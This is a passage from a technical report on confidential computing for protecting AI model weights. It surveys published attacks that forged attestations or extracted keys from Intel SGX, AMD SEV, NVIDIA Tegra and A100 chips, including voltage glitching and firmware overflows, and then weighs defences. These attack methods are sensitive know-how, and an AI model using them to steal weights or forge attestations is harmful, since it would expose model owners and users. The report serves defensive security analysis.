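The researchers examined what this would mean for Signal, a messaging service that was building a system to help users recover encrypted data with a short password. Enclaves on several servers would keep a shared count of wrong guesses and admit each other to the group after attestation. A single forged enclave could become the group's leader and change the count. A cluster of AI servers that pass a weight key to each other after attestation would have the same weakness, because a forged server could get the key by passing attestation with just one genuine server.

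### Why EPID hid the source of a leak

Intel designed SGX partly for home computers, whose users might not want online services to track their machines. If each processor signed with its own certified key, services could do this by comparing signatures. To prevent this, Intel used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), the group signature scheme that both Foreshadow and SGAxe attacked.

Under EPID, Intel assigns processors to large groups. To join, a processor identifies itself to Intel's server using a root provisioning key it shares with Intel. It then obtains a unique private signing key that Intel does not know. Verifiers check every member's signatures with the same group public key. In the unlinkable mode, neither the verifier nor Intel's service can tell whether two signatures came from the same machine.

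This privacy made a stolen key much more useful to a thief, who could use it to pose as a thousand different servers without any verifier being able to tell that the signatures all came from one processor. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that a single leaked key threatened trust in all of SGX until Intel revoked it. But someone had to recognise a forgery before Intel could revoke the key, and an unlinkable forgery looks like any other member's signature.

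Van Schaik and colleagues say an EPID group contains millions of processors. They also describe a pseudonymous mode that limits the danger by letting a verifier recognise repeated signatures from one machine, and Intel did not recommend the other, unlinkable mode by default. A verifier using the pseudonymous mode could notice that fifty supposed servers shared a pseudonym, but it couldn't tell from a single attestation that the key was stolen.

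Revoking stolen keys also slowed attestation for honest machines. The 2022 survey *SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik and colleagues, found that the work of each attestation grew in proportion to the number of revoked machines in the group. An attacker could therefore use revocation to shut down honest machines. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that extracting and publishing the keys of about 720,000 machines in one group could make every attestation in it take about an hour. They estimated that this attack would cost $36 million, or $50 per machine.

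Confidential GPUs don't have this problem. Each H100 presents its own device identity certificate, as each Intel processor now presents a PCK certificate, so a verifier can see when one identity is used in two places. NVIDIA gave up the privacy that EPID offered, but the owner of a data-centre GPU has much less reason than a home user to hide which chip they use.

### ÆPIC Leak and the months before Intel withdrew trust

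In August 2022, *ÆPIC Leak* (Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, 2022) described a flaw that did not involve speculative execution. The team read from undefined addresses in the part of the processor that manages interrupts. The processor returned stale data left over from transfers between its caches, including data from enclaves, when it should have returned nothing useful. The team extracted SGX attestation keys within a few seconds.

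Van Schaik and colleagues compared eight Intel processor generations from 2015 to 2021. Foreshadow affected the first three and ÆPIC Leak the last two. Another 2022 flaw, involving communication with devices through memory addresses (MMIO), affected all eight. A customer could not have avoided these leaks by always buying the latest chip.

Intel responds to such flaws with trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. The TCB is the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Intel first releases corrected microcode with a higher security version number, and owners install it. Later, Intel changes its attestation service so that machines with the old version no longer count as trusted. Until then, verifiers can receive the same clean result for a machine with a known leak as for a repaired one.

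*SGX.Fail* gives the dates for the 2022 flaws:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Intel publishes its advisories on the MMIO flaws |
| 9 August 2022 | ÆPIC Leak becomes public |
| October 2022 | Intel's service still rates vulnerable machines as trusted |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's revised date for withdrawing trust from some machines |
| January 2023 | Revised date for some popular servers and desktops |
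| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original deadline for machines using EPID |

Under Intel's original plan, a vulnerable machine could have passed attestation for seven months after ÆPIC Leak became public. Intel moved the cutoff earlier only after the researchers reported what they could do before then.

### Two services that handed over their secrets

The researchers tested the consequences on two commercial services. The first was Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private by processing them inside SGX enclaves. Its tokens were worth about $150 million in October 2022. Every participating server held the same 32-byte secret, the consensus seed, from which the network derived its encryption keys. The seed had not changed since the network launched private contracts in September 2020.

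Secret's procedure for admitting a server closely resembles releasing a weight key, except that the existing servers check the new one. If its attestation is acceptable and its hardware has no known vulnerabilities, they encrypt the seed to its public key.

The network's community believed that ÆPIC Leak didn't affect the network, because the network's documentation required a server feature that the processors in the original paper lacked. Van Schaik and colleagues bought an HPE server with a Rocket Lake processor, which the original paper hadn't tested, and extended the attack to it. Their server joined the network with old microcode because Intel still rated it as trusted. They then extracted the sealing key that the enclave had used to encrypt the seed on disk, and decrypted the seed.

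Anyone with the seed could decrypt every private transaction and account balance in the network's history, although the researchers decrypted only their own transactions. Secret blocked new servers, then excluded machines vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak and planned a move to a new seed. The new seed would protect only future transactions, because anyone who had copied the old one could still read everything encrypted under it.

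The second service was CyberLink's PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on PCs. It used an enclave to hide the keys that decrypt the discs. In this case, Intel had already withdrawn trust from the vulnerable machines, and its service reported them as out of date, but CyberLink accepted them anyway.

The researchers could therefore use an existing attack, Foreshadow, to obtain the attestation key from an unpatched Skylake processor. They then ran CyberLink's key-downloading program outside SGX with a forged attestation, and CyberLink's server sent it the disc keys. The team used those keys to play a disc on a Linux computer with no SGX support.

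If Intel had changed the machine's rating when the flaw became public, Secret would have been safe from this attack. That would not have helped CyberLink, which ignored the rating. A model owner therefore needs both a prompt warning from the chip's maker and a verifier that rejects the affected machines once the warning arrives.

### Why machines took so long to recover

Much of the delay came from the way SGX updates reached computers. A processor loses its microcode update when it loses power, so something has to load it again at every start. The operating system can do this, but too late for attestation under EPID, because the processor derives its keys for the current security version, or an earlier one, before the operating system starts. An update loaded this way can close the leak, but the machine still reports the old version number.

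The update therefore had to come through the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, so Intel depended on motherboard manufacturers. They must test each BIOS update carefully because a faulty one can disable the board. Van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched them for fixes to six SGX flaws. The median time from public disclosure to an available fix was 25 days for HP and 125 days for Lenovo. The median manufacturer took 52 days. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never received a fix.

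Microsoft released half of the corresponding Windows updates within a week of disclosure, although the slowest took almost three months. Even when a BIOS update is available, the owner usually has to install it by hand, and manufacturers often advise against installing it unless necessary. CyberLink's customers wanted to watch films at home, and many of them would have been unable to play their discs if the company had required an updated BIOS.

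Verifiers also have a reason to tolerate warnings in Intel's attestation results. Intel explains that a fully updated machine may still not get a clean result, because some permitted configurations are less secure than others. According to van Schaik and colleagues, Signal's software already treated one such warning, that an enclave might need extra hardening, as equivalent to "OK". A verifier that often sees warnings about healthy machines may start to overlook serious ones.

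An attacker, however, doesn't have to wait for a machine that its owner forgot to update. The researchers who broke Secret used their own server and deliberately kept the old microcode. Such an attack works until verifiers refuse the old version. How quickly honest owners install updates matters only indirectly, because it influences when Intel withdraws trust from machines that haven't been updated.

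### The case for waiting

Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes TCB recovery as a shared task in which all relevant parties must deploy the updates before attestation can confirm them. This suggests a reasonable argument for delaying the withdrawal of trust. If Intel withdrew trust on the day a flaw became public, nearly every honest machine would fail attestation at once, and many owners would have no update to install. Services that strictly follow Intel's rating would stop working. Others might start ignoring the rating, as CyberLink did, which would make later warnings less effective. Announcing a date in advance gives manufacturers time to test their updates and owners time to install them.

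The argument justifies some delay, but probably not seven months. Once researchers had shown the damage, Intel made its date for some machines more than three months earlier, so it could evidently have acted sooner than it first planned. Intel's approach also made the decision for every verifier. A film service might reasonably keep accepting vulnerable machines to avoid losing customers, but Secret had good reason to exclude them immediately and could not identify them from Intel's rating. EPID attestations include a group number that corresponds to the processor type and microcode version, but Intel doesn't publish what the numbers mean, so Secret needed help from Intel and the researchers to block the right ones.

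A model owner who refuses sound machines for a few weeks loses computing capacity only temporarily, but can't recover stolen weights. An owner who compares these losses would want to know which machines are vulnerable as soon as the flaw is public, even if most other customers would rather wait.

### Does a separate security processor close this route?

Foreshadow and SGAxe worked because the quoting enclave is a program that runs on the same cores, and uses the same caches, as the attacker's software. On an H100, customers' code runs on the GPU's main computing cores, while the small processors described earlier handle startup, keys and attestation. As far as public accounts show, customers' code and the signing code do not share an innermost cache, so neither attack has a direct equivalent on the H100, which is a real advantage over SGX.

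Theft by software is still possible. The security processors have to accept messages from outside, and a programming error in the code that reads those messages could expose their memory. The risk is greatest if the GPU System Processor (GSP) signs attestations, which an NVIDIA engineer has said it does, because the GSP also carries out the driver's commands. A cloud operator can start the GPU with their own driver and send it any messages they like before a model owner connects. If they found an error that revealed the device identity key, they could restart the GPU normally and use the key later.

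ÆPIC Leak worked without speculative execution, by reading from addresses that should have returned nothing. On an H100, the nearest equivalent to check may be the undocumented register fields that Gu and colleagues could still read from the host. Nobody has shown that any of these fields reveals a secret, and the keys may never pass near them. But Intel's processors had a similar undocumented gap that researchers didn't find until seven years after SGX first appeared.

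The server's CPU also remains exposed. When a model owner uses Intel TDX with a confidential GPU, Intel's quoting enclave still signs the CPU's half of the evidence, and it runs on the same cores as the operator's software. A new flaw like SGAxe would let an operator forge that half, however well NVIDIA protected its own keys. A flaw that exposed the confidential VM's memory would be worse, because the VM decrypts the weights there before sending them to the GPU, so the operator could copy them without forging anything.

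### Sealed secrets and later flaws

Sealing also helped SGX attackers because it left encrypted secrets on disk, including the EPID attestation key. An H100 recomputes its attestation key at every full reset, so it doesn't store it on disk. Neither NVIDIA's white papers nor Gu and colleagues' reconstruction describes a sealing function for GPU tenants. If NVIDIA offers none, its GPUs have no sealing key to steal, and an attacker would have to reach the fused secrets or the attestation key while the GPU is using them.

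A model owner can reintroduce the problem through the CPU. Secret's servers sealed the consensus seed to avoid having to pass attestation again after every restart. Van Schaik and colleagues warn that a later flaw can let an attacker extract secrets that a machine received while it was still trustworthy. An operator could keep a copy of the sealed file, leave the machine on its old microcode and wait for someone to publish an attack. Revoking the machine at that point would not protect the file.

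If the confidential VM instead requests the weight key at every start and never stores it, the operator has no such file. The owner then needs the key service to be available whenever a server restarts. The operator still has the encrypted weights, so any later mistake that releases the weight key would expose them.

### Withdrawing trust from GPUs

NVIDIA would face much the same delay after a leak, whether an attacker had used speculation, a firmware error or laboratory equipment. Someone has to discover the flaw, NVIDIA has to write and test a fix, operators have to install it, and verifiers have to start refusing the old version. Some of these steps should be quicker than they were for SGX. The GSP's firmware usually comes with the driver, which is part of the disk image that the model owner approves, so the owner can require the corrected firmware by changing the image and its expected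 measurement, without waiting for a motherboard manufacturer. Intel has made a similar improvement for processors that use its newer attestation scheme. Van Schaik and colleagues report that the operating system on those machines can install the microcode and raise the security version number without a BIOS update.

Firmware in the board's flash memory will probably take longer to update, because the operator has to install it and may have to interrupt paying customers' work. Data-centre staff are better equipped to install updates than PowerDVD's customers were, but they have a similar reason to postpone them. An operator, honest or dishonest, might ask the model owner to accept the old version for a few more weeks.

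NVIDIA would also have to decide when its own services should stop approving the vulnerable version. A verifier that relies only on NVIDIA's reference files will keep accepting the old measurements as long as those files list them as valid.

*SGX.Fail* recommends that developers plan for flaws before they appear, and stop affected machines from receiving secrets as soon as a flaw becomes known. A model owner would then have to withhold the weight key from every GPU of the affected type, including those in new or restarted servers, until a fix is available. Servers that already have the weights in memory could keep running, but the owner would have to decide whether to leave the weights there.

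## Secrets taken from AMD and NVIDIA security processors

In AMD's server processors, a small Arm core with its own memory holds the secret keys and signs attestations, while the operator's software runs on the main cores. SGX lacked this separation, but a confidential GPU has a similar one, so attacks on AMD's security processor are a closer precedent for the H100 than Foreshadow or SGAxe. Researchers have extracted AMD's device identity keys twice, once through a firmware error and once by disturbing the chip's power supply. Others have broken into NVIDIA's older security processors, but none reported extracting a device identity key.

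### A permanent key behind replaceable firmware

AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), the forerunner of SEV-SNP, in 2016. The security processor creates a separate encryption key for each VM, and the memory controller uses that key to encrypt the VM's memory. The hypervisor can still start, stop and schedule the VM but cannot read its data.

The security processor also holds the chip endorsement key (CEK), which is AMD's name for its device identity key. It derives this key from a 32-byte secret in the chip's fuses. From the top down, the chain of certificates runs:

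AMD root key → AMD signing key → CEK → platform key → key-exchange key

The security processor generates the last two keys itself. A customer checks the chain, uses the key-exchange key to set up an encrypted channel, and receives the VM's measurement through it. If the measurement is correct, the customer sends back a secret such as a disk encryption key. A model owner could send the key that decrypts its weights the same way.

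In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) extracted the CEK from three first-generation Epyc (Naples) server processors. The security processor loads its firmware from a flash chip on the motherboard. Its boot ROM starts a small operating system, which loads the firmware that handles SEV. An error in the operating system's signature check let the researchers substitute their own SEV firmware, which could read all of the security processor's memory. The attack did not always require physical access, because some motherboards accept an altered firmware image through their normal update mechanism. To prove they had the keys, the researchers signed the paper's title with them, and anyone could check the signatures against AMD's certificates.

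AMD had already corrected the error in newer firmware. But a Naples processor would run any version AMD had ever signed, so an attacker could reinstall a flawed one. AMD told the researchers that it could change a fuse setting to make the chips require a different firmware-signing key, which would block the old versions. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard manufacturers and found no sign that AMD had done this.

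Blocking the old firmware would not have stopped attackers from using keys they had already stolen. The CEK stayed the same for the life of the processor, whatever firmware it ran, so a valid CEK certificate was no evidence that the firmware was up to date. SEV let customers require a minimum API version, but the SEV firmware itself enforced that rule, and an attacker's firmware could report any version.

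#### How an operator could use a stolen CEK

A dishonest cloud operator could use a stolen CEK to sell SEV protection on a machine with SEV turned off, or on one that never had it. The customer's checks would succeed, and the operator would receive the disk key. Buhren and colleagues point out that even an operator with no interest in the data could have a financial motive. Hypervisors save memory by storing identical pages from different VMs only once, which they cannot do when each VM has its own encryption key. An operator could charge extra for encryption but leave it off to keep the memory savings.

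An administrator could also attack a VM that was already running on an uncompromised, fully updated server. Clouds often move VMs between servers, and with SEV the old server's security processor encrypts the VM's memory for the new server's security processor. The old server's security processor checks only that the new server has a valid certificate. With one CEK stolen from another processor, the administrator could pose as the destination and decrypt the VM's memory, provided that the customer had allowed migration.

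### A different key for each firmware version

Buhren and colleagues proposed making the CEK depend on the firmware version as well as the chip's secret. AMD adopted a similar approach in SEV-SNP with the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). Its construction is public because Buhren and Krachenfels reconstructed it from AMD's firmware in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021).

It relies on a hash function, SHA-384, that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The chip starts with a 48-byte secret, which can be written as s₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

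s₂₅₅ → s₂₅₄ → s₂₅₃ → … → s₁ → s₀

Firmware with security version number 7 receives s₇, which the chip reaches after 255 − 7 = 248 hashes. That firmware can compute s₆ with one more hash, but it can't compute s₈ because that would require reversing a hash. Firmware can therefore compute the secrets of older versions but not those of newer ones.

A real machine has several components with separate version numbers. AMD allows for eight numbers and has assigned four of them, which cover the boot code and operating system of the security processor, the SEV firmware and the CPU's microcode. When the chip reaches the right point for the first number, it adds eight zero bytes to the result and hashes it again. This starts a new chain for the second number, and the chip continues until it has included all eight. It then computes an elliptic-curve signing key from the final value:

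VCEK = function of (chip secret, version₀, version₁, …, version₇)

A customer gives AMD's key server the chip's identifier and the version numbers, and AMD returns a certificate for the matching VCEK. If an error in version 7 exposes that version's key, AMD can release version 8, and customers can insist on a version 8 certificate, which the stolen key does not match.

The chain also permits downgrades, so an up-to-date chip can report an older version for operators who need compatibility with older software. As a side effect, someone with the secret for an outdated first component can choose any version numbers for the later ones, up to the maximum of 255. Buhren and Krachenfels don't count this as a vulnerability, since the first component has more privileges than the later ones and a flaw in it would already compromise them. But a verifier has to set a minimum version for every component,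 because a certificate that lists the latest microcode doesn't show that the boot code is safe.

### How $42 of equipment defeated the version numbers

AMD's scheme works only if the boot ROM feeds the right version number into the hash chain. Buhren and Krachenfels attacked the boot ROM with a voltage fault. A brief enough drop in a processor's supply voltage can make it skip an instruction or compute a wrong result without crashing.

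When the security processor starts, its boot ROM loads AMD's public key from the flash chip, compares the key's hash with a value fixed in the ROM, and then uses the key to check the firmware. The researchers put their own public key in the flash chip and lowered the voltage during the comparison. They reset the processor and tried again each time it rejected the key, until it wrongly accepted the key and ran firmware they had signed.

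The attack required a microcontroller for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12. It worked on all three generations of Epyc that supported SEV at the time. The researchers tested one processor from each: the 7281 (Zen 1), the 7272 (Zen 2) and the 72F3 (Zen 3). Each attempt took about three seconds. With the best settings, the average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Preparing the Zen 3 system took less than four hours. The attack does not depend on a programming error, and AMD can't change the ROM in a finished chip.

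The attack defeats the VCEK because of where the boot ROM gets the first version number. It reads the number from a header attached to the firmware it is about to start. Normally AMD's signature covers the header, so an attacker can't alter it. Once the ROM has accepted the attacker's public key, the attacker can sign any header, and the researchers wrote in 255. The ROM then passed their firmware two secrets, one for version 255 and one for version 254. With a single hash at a time, these lead down to every other version:

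secrets for 255 and 254 → secrets for all lower versions → every possible VCEK for that chip

AMD cannot fix this by releasing new firmware, because the thief can already derive the key for any version number AMD chooses. The researchers confirmed this by deriving valid VCEKs for every possible combination of versions on their Zen 3 processor. They also derived the older, unversioned CEKs of all three processors. They explain that AMD ties the key to a version number but not to what the firmware does. Only AMD's signature links that number to the code, and the fault had removed the signature check.

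#### Two ways to profit

An operator could hide the microcontroller inside a server's case and start the server with altered SEV firmware. SEV has debugging commands that decrypt a VM's memory if the customer has given permission, and the altered firmware would run them without it. The VM's measurement doesn't cover the SEV firmware, so the customer would still see a successful attestation.

Alternatively, the attacker could buy an Epyc processor, extract its secrets and use them to forge attestations for a machine somewhere else. Data-centre guards and cameras would not stop this attack, because the attacker would not need to enter the building where the victim's VM runs. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that customers should consider SEV's remote attestation broken on all three generations. AMD acknowledged their findings but declined to make an official statement.

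This route matters most for model weights. When the server's CPU comes from AMD, a stolen VCEK lets an operator forge the CPU's half of the attestation evidence, as a stolen Intel key does on a TDX server. A thief who found a comparable fault in the H100 could attack the GPU's half in the same way, practising on H100s they owned, breaking several, and stopping after the first success.

### Tegra's boot ROM and the processor that was meant to replace it

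NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the main chip in the Nintendo Switch games console, combines a CPU and a GPU. In 2018, researchers disclosed an error in its boot ROM that lets someone with physical access run their own code on the chip over USB. The code runs before the chip blocks access to its secrets or drops any privileges, so it can read those secrets and start any software the attacker chooses. NVIDIA could fix the error only in chips it had not yet made.

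A later chip, the Tegra X2, had a similar error. According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, the researcher Katze used faults during startup to copy the boot ROM from a Magic Leap headset, then found a flaw in its USB recovery mode. NVIDIA can't repair this flaw with an update either. It also affects other products with the chip, such as Tesla's Autopilot computer, if an attacker can reach a USB connection.

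After the 2018 disclosure, Nintendo could no longer trust the Switch's main processor to check its own software. It gave the job to a Falcon, one of the small general-purpose processors that NVIDIA builds into its GPUs for tasks such as video decoding and power management. *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (hexkyz and SciresM, 2021) describes how the Falcon in the Tegra X1 protects its secrets. The chip can store 64 secrets in fuses. Any software can load code into the Falcon, but only code signed by NVIDIA can enter its "heavy secure" mode, in which the hardware prevents the main processor from reading the Falcon's memory. Each secret also has access rules, which may let code read the secret or only encrypt with it.

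Nintendo's new firmware made the Falcon decrypt and check the console's boot software with secrets that attackers did not have. vbe0201's *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* recounts how several people defeated this protection. The signed code copied a block of data into memory and took the block's length from a table that it never checked. An oversized block overwrote the stored address where the program should continue, which let the attackers run fragments of NVIDIA's signed code in an order they chose.

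The attackers obtained the keys for signing and encrypting particular stages of the firmware, and a secret that is the same in every Tegra X1. By attacking a later stage, they also found a way to compute signatures that the Falcon would accept for any code, which let them run their own programs in the mode NVIDIA had reserved for itself.

The attackers could not read a fused private key that is different in each console. Its access rules, which NVIDIA built in hardware, let the signed code use the key but not copy it out. This was the only barrier in vbe0201's account that held when the others failed. In practice the attackers did not need to read the key, because the firmware's normal purpose was to derive another key from it and return the result.

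These keys protected a console's software and storage. They were not certified identities that a remote verifier would check, so stealing them did not let anyone impersonate a console the way someone with a stolen CEK can impersonate a processor.

### Three breaks of the A100's silicon

GA100 is the chip inside the A100, the data-centre GPU that came before the H100. In 2021, NVIDIA also sold it in the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card, with most of its computing power and memory disabled. When mining became unprofitable, these cards became cheap, and their owners had a strong reason to remove the restrictions. In 2026, this led to three separate demonstrations that the chip's protections could fail.

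#### Pry's attack on signed Falcon code

Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published *A Canary in the Crypto Mine* in June 2026. The "canary" in the title is a common defence against the kind of overwriting that defeated the Switch. A program places a known value beside its record of where to continue. Before using the record, the program compares the value with a reference copy, because an attacker who overwrites the record will normally overwrite the value too.

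King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) explains why the defence failed. A signed program on the Falcon copied signature data from the host computer without limiting its length, and it kept the reference copy of the canary in the same writable memory as everything else. Overly long signature data could therefore overwrite the canary, its reference copy and the record with one repeated value, so the two canaries still matched and the check passed.

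The program started each copy by writing a few numbers into registers, and a separate hardware unit did the copying. Automated tools that look for unsafe copying did not recognise those writes as a copy. The program ran the same steps in the same order each time, so Pry could predict the exact state of the Falcon's memory without observing it. He built a simulator to work out the attack in advance.

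Pry took control of NVIDIA's signed program in heavy secure mode. He then let the host write to the registers that override the chip's fuse settings, and used them to restore computing power and memory. The attack ran entirely in software. He did not obtain NVIDIA's signing keys, and King of Computer Media's account does not mention him reading a device identity key or any other fused secret.

#### A guessed key and a changed fuse

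*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a talk at a hacker conference in Darmstadt in September 2026, described another way to unlock the same card. NVIDIA ships two encrypted copies of each piece of GA100 firmware, one for production and one for testing. In some test copies, identical blocks of plaintext were encrypted to identical ciphertext, which revealed where the empty space was. Krohn's group used this to guess the test key, a simple rearrangement of a well-known constant. They could then read the firmware, find an overflow in it and take control. The guessed key decrypts test firmware but does not sign anything or identify a GPU.

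In November, *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) reported a voltage fault that lets someone with the card blow any fuse they choose. Kate turned an 8 GB card into an 80 GB card that ran about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100 in one test of arithmetic speed. A blown fuse is practically impossible to restore, so Kate argues that blowing one should only make a chip more restricted, but on the card's GA100 chip, blowing some fuses removes restrictions. She told NVIDIA before publishing, and another researcher had found the same flaw independently. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that other owners have since repeated the result with a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a small hobbyist board.

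Kate's method changes fuses, and her results concern memory and performance. She does not report reading a secret from the fuses. None of the three GA100 attacks would therefore let anyone forge an attestation for a confidential GPU. An A100 is also unlikely to hold the necessary key, because NVIDIA introduced confidential GPUs only with the next generation.

### What changed with Hopper and Blackwell

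Attackers gained a new target with NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the H100's device identity key, and a copy of that key is more valuable to them than a few extra gigabytes of memory.

NVIDIA also strengthened the startup process. On GA100, Pry and Krohn's group attacked signed Falcon code that helps start the GPU. On Hopper, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts the GPU System Processor instead, and some boards have a separate security chip that checks the GPU's firmware beforehand. NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the H100, quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), lists rollback protection and key revocation among the security chip's functions. Rollback protection requires secure storage for the lowest firmware version the chip will accept. Naples lacked this protection, and the Switch's Falcon had no way to revoke an old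 signature, so both kept running code whose flaws were already public.

King of Computer Media's warning about Hopper and Blackwell remains relevant despite these additions. It argues that a memory error in newly signed firmware could let a malicious host break the isolation of those GPUs too. Pry demonstrated this only on GA100, and nobody has shown that the vulnerable code runs on an H100. But rollback protection stops only old errors from returning and doesn't address errors in the current version, and few outsiders have examined the NVIDIA firmware that runs on FSP, SEC2 and the GPU System Processor. On Blackwell, NVIDIA is probably moving early trust decisions into SEC2, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of how these GPUs protect data. That change would bring new code to a sensitive stage of startup.

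Kate's result is more worrying in one respect, because GA100 belongs to one of the two generations in which NVIDIA says it introduced its countermeasures against fault injection. Either the countermeasures did not cover the fuse controller or the fault bypassed them. Hopper may well be better protected, but this result makes NVIDIA's assurance harder to rely on.

If a similar fault worked on an H100, an attacker might try to blow a fuse that turns on debugging. The H100's attestation report includes the debug setting, so a verifier should notice the change unless the attacker has also taken over the code that signs the report. Remote customers could not check this setting on the GA100.

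### Tying keys to code instead of version numbers

Buhren and Krachenfels suggested replacing AMD's version numbers with hashes of the firmware, as in the DICE design. In their attack, the boot ROM wrongly accepted the researchers' firmware but otherwise worked normally. If it had hashed that firmware and mixed the hash into the key, the researchers would have received a key specific to their own firmware, and AMD would never have certified that key.

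The table below applies both methods to the attacks on AMD and on the Switch's Falcon, assuming that the boot ROM still computes hashes correctly and that only AMD or NVIDIA can certify the resulting keys.

| Attack | Keys tied to version numbers | Keys tied to a hash of the code |
|---|---|---|
| AMD firmware error, 2019 | The thief gets keys for the flawed version and older ones | The thief gets the flawed version's key |
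| AMD voltage fault, 2021 | The thief gets keys for every version | The thief gets a key that no verifier accepts |
| Falcon firmware error | The thief gets keys for the flawed version and older ones | The thief gets the flawed version's key |

Tying a key to a hash of the code that uses it can't protect the key from a bug in that code. NVIDIA, for example, had already tied some of its Falcon firmware's keys to code. A special instruction encrypts the running program's signature with a fused secret, so a different program gets a different key. The attackers made NVIDIA's genuine program execute the instruction for them, which produced the genuine key. Fixing the bug would have changed the key, but the Switch's existing software needed the old one.

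Every firmware change, even one unrelated to security, would give an AMD processor a new key that needs a new certificate. An operator could no longer report an older firmware version for compatibility. In the scheme Buhren and colleagues proposed in 2019, AMD's server calculates each chip's keys to certify them, so AMD would have to store a secret for every processor. A break-in at AMD could expose them all.

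NVIDIA avoids that central store by having each GPU certify its own attestation key. On the H100, the attestation key already depends on firmware measurements, much as Buhren and Krachenfels recommended. The permanent device identity key that certifies it does not depend on them. If altered firmware can use the device identity key, the H100 has the same weakness as AMD's original CEK, but one level higher in the certificate chain. NVIDIA has not published enough to rule this out.

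### Making faults harder to cause

Chips can detect disturbances and shut down in response. Smartcards commonly contain circuits that monitor the supply voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels cite a 2020 NVIDIA patent in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor each other and raise an alarm if one supply changes suddenly. They consider the idea promising but warn that some voltage changes could still cause an error without triggering the alarm.

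The researchers are less hopeful about protecting the voltage regulator. AMD's processor sends commands to a regulator on the motherboard, and the researchers sent false commands over the same wires. AMD could authenticate the commands, but an attacker could then replace the regulator. Even if AMD moved the regulator inside the chip, an attacker could cause faults with electromagnetic pulses, which need no electrical contact.

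Careful programming helps against all of these methods. A boot ROM can repeat an important comparison, represent "valid" and "invalid" with values that differ in many bits, and count its steps to confirm that it has not skipped any. An attacker then has to cause several precise errors in one startup. But each check takes time and complicates code that the maker can never correct. No existing model covers every error that a fault might cause, so makers can't confidently calculate an attacker's remaining chance of success.

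A defence that only lowers the attack's success rate might not be enough to protect model weights. The AMD attack succeeded after hundreds of automatic attempts at three seconds each. If a defence made success a hundred times rarer, the average wait on Zen 3 would rise from 46.5 minutes to a little over three days, and a thief who wanted a valuable model could easily wait that long. A chip that counted suspicious resets and permanently disabled its identity key after too many would be more of an obstacle, although a server with a faulty power supply could then lose its key without being attacked.

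### Caliptra and the limits of open designs

In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA presented Caliptra, an open-source security processor that manufacturers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips. The project publishes its hardware description, firmware and boot ROM. Caliptra follows the DICE approach and stores private keys in a hardware vault, so firmware can request signatures but can't read the keys. NVIDIA had already announced Hopper when the companies presented the project.

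Open designs give outsiders a chance to find mistakes in a boot ROM before a manufacturer makes millions of copies. Secrecy has not kept attackers out for long. Katze copied the Tegra X2's boot ROM, and Krohn's group decrypted GA100 firmware with a guessed key. AMD encrypted the security processor's firmware on Zen 3, but Buhren and Krachenfels used their voltage fault to make the chip decrypt it. Meanwhile, defenders without the time or willingness to break into the hardware could not inspect the code.

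Publication would have helped most against the programming errors on Naples, the Tegra chips and GA100. It would not have stopped either voltage attack by itself, because resistance to faults depends partly on the layout of the finished chip and the circuits around it, which differ between manufacturers that use the same design. Customers also have no simple way to confirm that the GPU in a distant rack matches the published files, so they still have to trust its maker.

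The key vault would address a different weakness. AMD's security processor exposed the secrets behind the CEK and VCEK to its firmware in readable form, so whoever controlled the firmware could copy them. A vault would force an attacker to use the key on the chip itself, much as the Switch's Falcon did with its per-console key. For attestation, however, brief use could be enough. With one signature from the chip's device identity key, an attacker could certify an attestation key that they generated on another computer. They could then unplug the chip and keep signing attestations with that key until someone revoked the certificate.

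## Attestation forged on fully updated servers, 2025 and 2026

Updates fix many of the flaws described so far, and a careful verifier can require them. In 2025 and 2026, however, several research teams forged attestations on fully updated Intel and AMD servers. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted a signing key from the processor. DDRop, Fabricked and Mior made the processor sign a false statement without extracting the key, so revoking a key does much less to stop these attacks.

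### How encrypted memory reveals equal values

On personal computers, SGX could encrypt up to 512 MB of memory. The processor also checked that nobody had altered the encrypted data or replaced it with an old copy. These checks need extra storage and memory traffic for every block they protect, so the overhead is large on a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Intel raised the limit to 1 TB for its server processors but, as Chuang and colleagues explain, removed both checks to do so.

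The server processors also use deterministic encryption, which involves no random number or counter:

ciphertext = function of (secret key, memory address, data)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the memory receives the same ciphertext twice. Someone watching the memory can't decrypt the ciphertext but can see when a value repeats. Suppose a program stores the digits of a secret binary number at one address, one after another. With the ciphertexts shortened to four characters, the observer might see:

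| Write | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret digit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ciphertext | 7F2A | C91E | C91E | 7F2A | C91E |

The observer can tell from the bottom row alone that the number is either 01101 or 10010. If they learn one digit some other way, they know the whole number. A counter in the encryption would have made all five ciphertexts different.

Chip makers knew about this weakness and tried to keep attackers from seeing the ciphertext. Wilke notes in a University of Lübeck dissertation that SGX and TDX block software on the server from reading or writing it, while SEV-SNP originally blocked only writing. AMD later added an option called ciphertext hiding that also blocks reading. But these protections only stop software. The ciphertext still travels over wires between the processor and the memory modules, and an attacker with physical access to the server can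 record it by putting an interposer between a module and its socket.

### A signing key read from memory traffic

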